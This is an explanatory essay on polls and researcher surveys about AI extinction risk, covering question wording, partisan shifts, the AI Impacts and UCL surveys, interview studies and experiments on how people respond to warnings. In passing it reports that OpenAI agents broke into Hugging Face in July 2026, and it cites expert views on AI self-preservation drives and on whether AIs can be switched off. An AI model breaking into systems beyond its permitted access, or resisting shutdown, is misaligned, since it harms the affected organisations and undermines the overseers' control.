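| Politico, reported by The Blaze | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | At least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

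Changing the time limit can more than double the result, as the two Rethink Priorities figures show. YouGov set no limit and got 44% in the same month, but its answer options also differed.

Headline writers also choose which answers to count. Politico's 63% includes everyone who saw a moderate risk, and without them the figure is 37%. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, also describes all these people as afraid. Public First asked them to judge the size of a risk, and someone can see a moderate risk without fearing it.

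Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" is ambiguous, because people may use it to say how probable they think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, since even a 1% chance of everyone dying is serious, and the question required only that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. But in YouGov's poll, the wording made almost no difference for AI, with 46% for "concerned" and 44% for "likely". It mattered more for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about.

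Merely naming a threat seems to make people worry about it. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% of people said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same survey, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is illogical, because nuclear war is only one way humanity could end. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than the general one that includes it. One person in ten was concerned about all nine threats YouGov listed, and 25% were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. The answers about aliens suggest that some people simply go along with a question, which probably explains part of the 46% who were concerned about AI. It can't explain all of it, because far more people were concerned about AI than about aliens.

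Ready-made statements have a similar weakness, because some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In April 2026 King's College London (2026) asked 2,000 people in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with statements such as "I am afraid of AI". While 41% agreed with that statement, only 14% agreed strongly. Far fewer people might have mentioned AI if they had been asked in an open question what they were afraid of.

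Poll results also depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm. When Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and only 39% said it did more harm than good. The two polls asked about slightly different things, but leaving out a middle answer can easily make mild unease look like opposition.

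Wording doesn't always change poll results much. In 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it quoted technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also included their critics' arguments.

### Polls from advocacy groups

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute first gave people short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. This was sensible,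 since many people have never come across the terms, but it means the answers come from people who had just been briefed on the subject.

The AI Policy Institute (2026), another advocacy group, asked in June 2026 about government tests of new AI models. It told respondents that the tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, then gave supporters' reasons for testing. People who have just read about nuclear attacks are unlikely to object to a safety test.

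Pollsters with no stake in the matter have also found wide support for caution, but less for stopping. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politico found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% against. The Future of Life Institute's 64% is higher than either figure for stopping, but its question was about superhuman AI, which nobody relies on yet.

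### Whether the incidents of 2026 raised concern

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September several current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. If alarming news makes the public take the risk more seriously, polls from that autumn should show it.

General opinion of AI changed little between March and September. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, a difference smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error. The larger change came earlier, when the figure rose from 44% in April 2025. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to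 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026, when Pew last asked.

Concern about extinction probably rose, at least among liberals. YouGov found that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, at 45% and 44%. The rise seems to be recent. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which only 37% of all adults were concerned. A year later, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. Since AI is a technology, no more than 41% could have been concerned about AI at that point if people answered consistently, so most of the increase would have come in the middle of 2026. This is only a reasonable guess, because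 the answers about aliens and nuclear weapons show that people are not so consistent.

People who feared AI after the summer worried more about humans misusing it than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more people worried that humans would use it to harm others. These results fit Michael Nielsen's version of the argument for AI risk better than the usual one about misaligned goals.

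The evidence on salience is weaker. The September questions measured how worried people were, whereas The Argument had asked respondents to choose between issues. Gallup's list of midterm priorities at the end of October gives no sign that AI had joined the leading issues, but the list would not reveal a smaller change, such as a doubling of The Argument's 6%.

Americans seem to be paying more attention to AI's local effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years barely changed, from 42% to 39%. The second survey ended on 19 July, so the Hugging Face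 break-in can't explain much of this. People trying to draw attention to extinction risk may find that voters become interested in AI as a political issue because of their electricity bills.

### The parties change places

The danger that AI risk will become a partisan issue looks more serious now than it did a year ago. In 2023, according to Pew, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison concluded from its survey that October that AI was not a polarised issue. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, who grew more concerned, and conservative Republicans, who grew less so.

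Pew's figures show the parties changing places more than moving apart, since the gap between them shrank from 13 points in 2023 to seven. Division is clearer on YouGov's question about extinction, where the gap between liberals and conservatives grew from three points in 2023 to 17 now. Politico's results were mixed, as 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of the left and 44% of the right wanted a pause.

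Politicians may be teaching voters which side to take. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. But Sanders also headlined a Washington event on AI with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, so the sides were not yet fixed.

### Depth of belief and willingness to act

People sometimes invent an opinion because a pollster has asked for one, and one way to check is to ask them again later. Annenberg measured the correlation between answers that the same people gave four months apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, close to the 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. So most people have a real opinion about AI in general, though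 not a very firm one. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and opinions on that could easily be less stable, since hardly anybody needs to have one.

Some people may also hide what they think. Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit this belief and attributed it to others instead. Or people may have overestimated how worried everybody else was. The results are consistent with both explanations.

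Support for an AI policy is a poor guide to whether someone worries about catastrophic risks. When the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI, both people who worried about these risks and people who didn't backed six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" at AI companies and stronger export controls on AI chips. If this holds more widely, advocates of fairly mild rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. They would still have to persuade politicians that voters care enough to reward them for acting, and the 6% in The Argument's poll suggests that few do.

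It is also easy to support a policy before anyone has said what it would require. The Argument found that voters would back a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear, but its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that this could mean $15,000 or $50,000 a year. Americans told CBS News that AI development should slow down, but most of them also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A poll can record both views without showing which one people would give up. It also can't show how many of the 27% who think extinction likely would change their vote, give money or go to a meeting about it.

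How much AI matters to voters could still change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that voters would rank AI higher only after a crisis.

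## What surveys and interviews show about AI researchers

In 2024 two teams surveyed AI researchers and got results that look contradictory, mostly because they asked different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked what one thing most worried researchers about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI, asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, and half put it at 10% or more. It would go too far to conclude from the first result that existential risk is a fringe concern, or from the second that the field thinks its own work is terribly dangerous.

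### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues suspected that a few powerful voices were distorting the public's view of what AI researchers believe. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, and they analysed 4,260 responses.

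The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis were only 4.3% of those who received an invitation. Of the 4,260, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had doctorates. Some were scientists in other fields who apply AI, or social scientists who study it, so the sample is much broader than the group of people who build the most advanced systems.

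These researchers were far more positive about AI than the public. 87% of them thought that its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of people in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The two groups agreed more about harms. When they chose from a list, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

The question about researchers' greatest worry was open-ended, and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team assigned each answer to up to three of about 50 categories.

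| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
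| AI progress might stall | 1.0% |

The figure for existential risk depends on how the team categorised answers. For example, it counted one researcher's comment that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" as an unspecified fear about safety. Existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent systems, unspecified safety and disempowerment add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is more than malicious use alone, but a fair comparison would also combine the categories about people's use of AI, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. In 2024, researchers were about twice as likely to put people's use of AI first as to put the behaviour of advanced AI first.

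The team also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining it. About 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest neither agreed nor disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Researchers who doubted AGI were more likely to complain about hype (10% compared with 2%).

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This looks like the outcome Karnofsky fears, in which people grasp AI's power but not its danger. The survey shows that many people in the field expect AGI without giving much priority to its dangers, though it can't show whether warnings about AI risk contributed to this.

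### Greatest worry and any worry

Asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show how many have a lesser one, and neither does asking for the likeliest cause of extinction. AI Impacts' latest survey instead asked how much concern various possible developments over the next 30 years deserved. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Many of that 46% would presumably have told the London team that they worried most about something else.

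The 3% shows that existential risk comes first for very few researchers. This matters for recruitment, because people mostly choose research topics according to what comes first for them. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from this figure that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence, but their question can't support that.

### Asking for probabilities

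AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the Hugging Face break-in. Portfolio reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

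The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. About 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

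The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in about a year, but this overstates how much opinion changed. People like round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when only a few of them change their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that between 38% and 51% already gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording, so the median was already close to moving up to 10%.

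Researchers also expect advanced AI much sooner than they used to. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 a year later. But when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that researchers don't have a precise forecast in mind.

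O'Donovan and colleagues think this approach is misguided. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had similarly criticised the framing of the 2023 survey and its connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly concentrated on AI.

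Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had answered most of this before the London paper came out in March 2026. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) accepts that the forecasts are rough estimates and probably not very reliable. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even uncertain guesses are enough to disprove that. Governments also have to guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge.

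The London team is right that the numbers look more exact than they are. The team's criticism that AI Impacts neglects other worries is less convincing, because the survey also asks about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule, and in 2023 half the respondents saw questions about such risks before any mention of extinction. Disagreement is also visible in the answers, which range from almost nothing to 100%.

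A bigger problem is that people can leave out part of the question when they quote the results. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", omitting the half of the question about disempowerment. Grace says she doesn't know how much of the probability researchers assign to literal extinction, but she sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

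### Who answers, and how much thought they have given it

Most researchers didn't reply to either survey, so the results could be skewed if worried people were more likely to respond. Grace thinks her method handles this better than the London team's. Her 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and she puts theirs at 4%. She wrote to everyone she could reach who had published in the six venues, offered payment, sent many reminders and kept the word "risk" out of the invitation. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit on seeing the questions about extinction. Her response rate fell to about 10% in 2024, which reduced her advantage.

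In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how large the response bias could be. In his example, researchers who put the risk of disaster at 10% or more are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, and they make up 40 of every 100 respondents. Dividing the 40 by three to correct for this leaves about 13, alongside the other 60. The true share is then 13 out of 73, or about 18%, which Christiano rounds to 20%. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and the same correction would still leave about 26%.

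Grace doubts that the bias is nearly as strong. In 2023 she looked separately at people who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of machines smarter than humans, since they were unlikely to have answered the survey out of concern about AI risk. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the subject.

This answers the charge of bias well, but it makes the figures look less like considered opinions. One of the options was "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who ticks that box and then writes "5%" has probably made up the number on the spot. Grace mentions a 2023 experiment in which the experimenters showed people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were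 nearly a million times lower than usual. She replies that nobody has repeated the result, as far as she knows, and that researchers who have thought a great deal about the subject give numbers similar to, or slightly higher than, those from researchers who haven't. The second point is stronger, because if the 5% were only a hasty guess, careful thought should lower it.

Researchers who accept that the risk is real also disagree about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

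### What happened when someone made the argument in person

Surveys show what researchers think before anyone has argued with them. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, the Stanford researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented them with the two middle steps of the risk argument, which are that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

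The researchers were split on both arguments. On the first, some said that engineers would solve alignment during normal development, or would test systems and fix the faults before release. Others said that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that humans have alignment problems too and society copes. On the second, the usual objections were that nobody would design a system with such an incentive, or that people or other AIs would supervise it. Seventeen said they worried more about misuse, and eleven mentioned other large dangers they considered worse.

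About 22% said that AGI would never arrive. Some of these opinions were not very firm. Of 30 people who said at some point that AGI would not happen, nine also estimated, in the same conversation, when it might happen.

Five or six months later, Gates contacted the researchers again, and 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. About 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are strong results for one conversation, but Gates had no comparison group, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have overstated its effects. A lasting effect could also mean that a researcher had thought of better objections. Still, the 15% figure is hard to explain by politeness alone, and it could encourage a campaign that cares more about recruiting researchers than winning votes.

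In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) advises future interviewers that established researchers have well-developed views of their subject, so changing their minds takes real dialogue, and that arguments that persuade young effective altruists may not persuade them. Gates compares the process to therapy, where the relationship matters apart from what anyone says, and suspects that the interviewer has to be part of the researchers' community to some degree. These are one interviewer's impressions, but they suggest that conversations between colleagues would persuade researchers better than books or press campaigns.

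### How common the objections are

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell listed the denials he had met, many of them from other AI researchers, such as the claims that superhuman AI is impossible, that it is too soon to worry and that people could just switch a dangerous machine off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured how many experts hold views like these. Field turned common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into statements and asked 111 experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

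| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
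| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The abstract gives the first figure as 78%. It is high, but "catastrophic" need not mean extinction. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must think both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the danger. These views are compatible, and many of the researchers who hear the risk claim, accept some of it and carry on as before may hold both.

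Field found that experts' answers tended to fall into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool usually thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could turn them off and that the warnings were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected systems to try to preserve themselves and favoured caution. The disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is also largely about whether AI will remain under human control.

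Many of the experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, or had heard of it but knew nothing more. Another 21% knew the term well or fairly well, a figure the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

The experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. The evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. They know the jargon and worry a great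 deal, so they could have produced much of the correlation by themselves. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test. Each expert read one of four short texts: an extract by Russell, Bill Joy's old warning about several technologies, a vivid passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts found Russell's extract the most convincing. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. According to Field, Gates had found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning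 researchers to philosophical writing. These results are consistent with that preference, but so far the only evidence of lasting changes of mind comes from conversations.

### Testing the reasons for disengaging

Researchers often say they don't trust an argument without data. Some of Gates's interviewees wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems before they would consider working on it. One of Field's experts complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predictions that extend a line on a graph, and pointed out that the same reasoning would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

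If this is what keeps researchers away, they should worry more as evidence of misbehaving AI accumulates. The rise in AI Impacts's figures between 2023 and 2024 is consistent with this, although AI also became much more capable in that time, which could have had the same effect. A large survey since July 2026 would be more informative, but there is only a small one, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. But most saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society. Without an earlier survey to compare with, nobody can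 tell whether the summer's events changed these opinions.

There is better evidence for another explanation, that the risk is remote from researchers' daily work. Gates asked 55 people whether they would consider alignment research, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly said that they had different skills and priorities and that the problem was not theirs to solve. Many interviewees assumed that companies or governments were dealing with it. Researchers can accept that a risk is serious without working on it, just as a cancer specialist can believe that antibiotic resistance will kill millions of people and go on studying tumours. If this remoteness is the main obstacle, a well-defined technical problem should attract more researchers than a more frightening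 warning would.

Professional identity may lead people to resist a claim that makes their life's work look like a threat to humanity. This is harder to test, because no survey has measured it directly. O’Donovan and colleagues found some signs of it, since many researchers blamed the users of AI for its harms and treated the technology as neutral. But two-thirds of the same researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Few of Field's experts thought that safety work wasted time. People who felt that their profession was under attack would probably have answered differently.

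Financial interests may also lead researchers to dismiss the risk. If so, researchers in companies should dismiss it more often than academics, but the results are mixed. In the London survey, researchers in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much. Field's industry experts were also more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to say that AGI was too far away to worry about or that safety work was a waste of time. Field's survey included only about 18 industry experts, so these differences are weak evidence. In AI Impacts's much larger 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of disaster was at least 5% in both industry and academia.

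Some of the most worried researchers work for the AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial interests may also lead people to overstate the risk, since safety researchers earn their living from working on it and a company may like its product to sound powerful. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

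Finally, researchers may dislike the people who make the argument. One of Field's experts criticised a text by comparing its reasoning to that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2024 Grace let people who had declined her survey explain why. Only 12 replied, and two said they wanted to avoid helping campaigns to slow AI or drawing attention away from other problems.

Grace also has rough evidence of how researchers see MIRI. In 2022 she sent survey invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. Invitations with each logo got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She was trying to raise the response rate and did not run a proper experiment, but if most researchers strongly disliked MIRI, its logo should have put some of them off. Answering a survey takes little effort, though, so researchers might do it for a group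 they dislike but be less willing to work with that group or sign its letters.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step further away. Those who produce the knowledge have seen the awkward choices and failed tests behind it, while its users and promoters see only the finished product. Outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise are also less certain than this middle group. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

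If he is right about AI, the most confident statements about extinction, whether they predict it or dismiss it, should come from people who are near the research but not doing it. O'Donovan and colleagues say that their results support this idea and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. But they did not ask anyone how certain they were. They found that researchers worry about many different things, and people with different worries can each be sure of their own views.

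They also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Seeing both is not uncertainty either, since someone can be sure that AI will do great good and great harm. The public scored higher on the survey's measure of ambiguous attitudes, at 46% compared with 29% for the scientists. That might fit the far side of MacKenzie's curve, but the comparison leaves out the people in the middle, whom his claim is mainly about.

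AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents people at the few companies with the most advanced AI systems, because those companies now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with 12 current and former employees of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. According to SMARTmania, Palisade says its sample is unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

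Irving's 50% estimate is, in one sense, what MacKenzie would predict, because 50% is the most uncertain answer to a yes-or-no question. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also spent his career close to the technology and puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Estimates from people further away vary just as much. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. Three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and some said too little was known to estimate it.

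In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually become developers themselves, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

Testing MacKenzie's claim properly would mean asking researchers how close they are to the work and how wide a range of probabilities they consider reasonable. It would also require defining "the work". In Field's 2025 survey, the most worried experts knew more about the theory of AI safety but slightly less about ordinary machine learning. An engineer who trains today's models and a theorist who studies future ones could each claim to be closer to the subject, and neither has worked directly on superintelligence, since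 it doesn't exist yet.

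## Experiments on how people respond to warnings of extinction

About a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to end humanity but don't rank it among their top two issues. Polls can't explain why, but experiments might, because researchers randomly assign people to read different texts. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the texts.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with anything outside their own experience. Psychologists have also suggested that people judge risks by the examples they remember, and that they barely feel the difference between large numbers of victims. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they are extrapolating from research on other subjects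 and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

### Remembered examples and numbers of victims

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named this habit the availability heuristic, demonstrated it in 1973 by playing people lists of 39 names. If a list had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, listeners tended to think it had more women, and they made the opposite mistake when the men were famous. In all, 80 of the 99 listeners misjudged which sex had more names.

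People who list likely causes of extinction put AI below nuclear war and pandemics, perhaps because nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. Even asteroids have a famous precedent in the extinction of the dinosaurs. Films such as *The Terminator* offer fictional examples, but Trippenbach and colleagues think these films make the danger feel like fantasy.

However, people don't seem to underestimate the chance of extinction in general. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction from any cause was within a hundred years. The median answer was 5%, close to the 6% that 80 specialists in extinction risks had given for this century. A lack of examples may affect which cause people think of first, but it can't explain why people who already expect a catastrophe give it so little priority.

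In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues ran what is now the standard demonstration of insensitivity to numbers. They asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. If people think about human deaths in the same way, the deaths of eight billion people may not feel much worse to them than the deaths of everyone in one city.

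Coleman and colleagues tried to correct for this. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. One group first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so a much smaller chance of it should be enough to make it the highest priority. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the other. But both groups gave extinction almost the same priority when they had to weigh it against healthcare, education and three other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, the averages were 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that chance could easily produce.

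In another experiment, with 568 people, Coleman and colleagues spent 10–15 minutes teaching one group to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, a calculation known as expected value. The lesson, which used examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, didn't change people's priorities either. It does seem to have lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction. Those who took it gave a median estimate of 5%, compared with 12% among those who didn't.

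The researchers suspect that people's priorities are relatively fixed. This may be too strong, because the comparison group in the first experiment averaged 0.54, while the untrained group in the second averaged −0.68 on a very similar scale. That gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention, so people's answers may depend heavily on the surrounding questions. In an earlier survey by the same team, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority. But 71% thought extinction was less likely than it would need to be to deserve that priority, so at least a third must have said both.

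People are therefore probably insensitive to numbers in this area, but nobody has shown that correcting this makes them care more. A simpler explanation is that people feel powerless, which gives them a good reason to think about something else. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, Americans rated governments 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens 3.0.

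### Exponential growth and distance

Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After one year the system can do eight-hour tasks, and after three years it can do 512-hour tasks. Someone who extended a straight line from the first year would expect only 22-hour tasks after three years.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially, and often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

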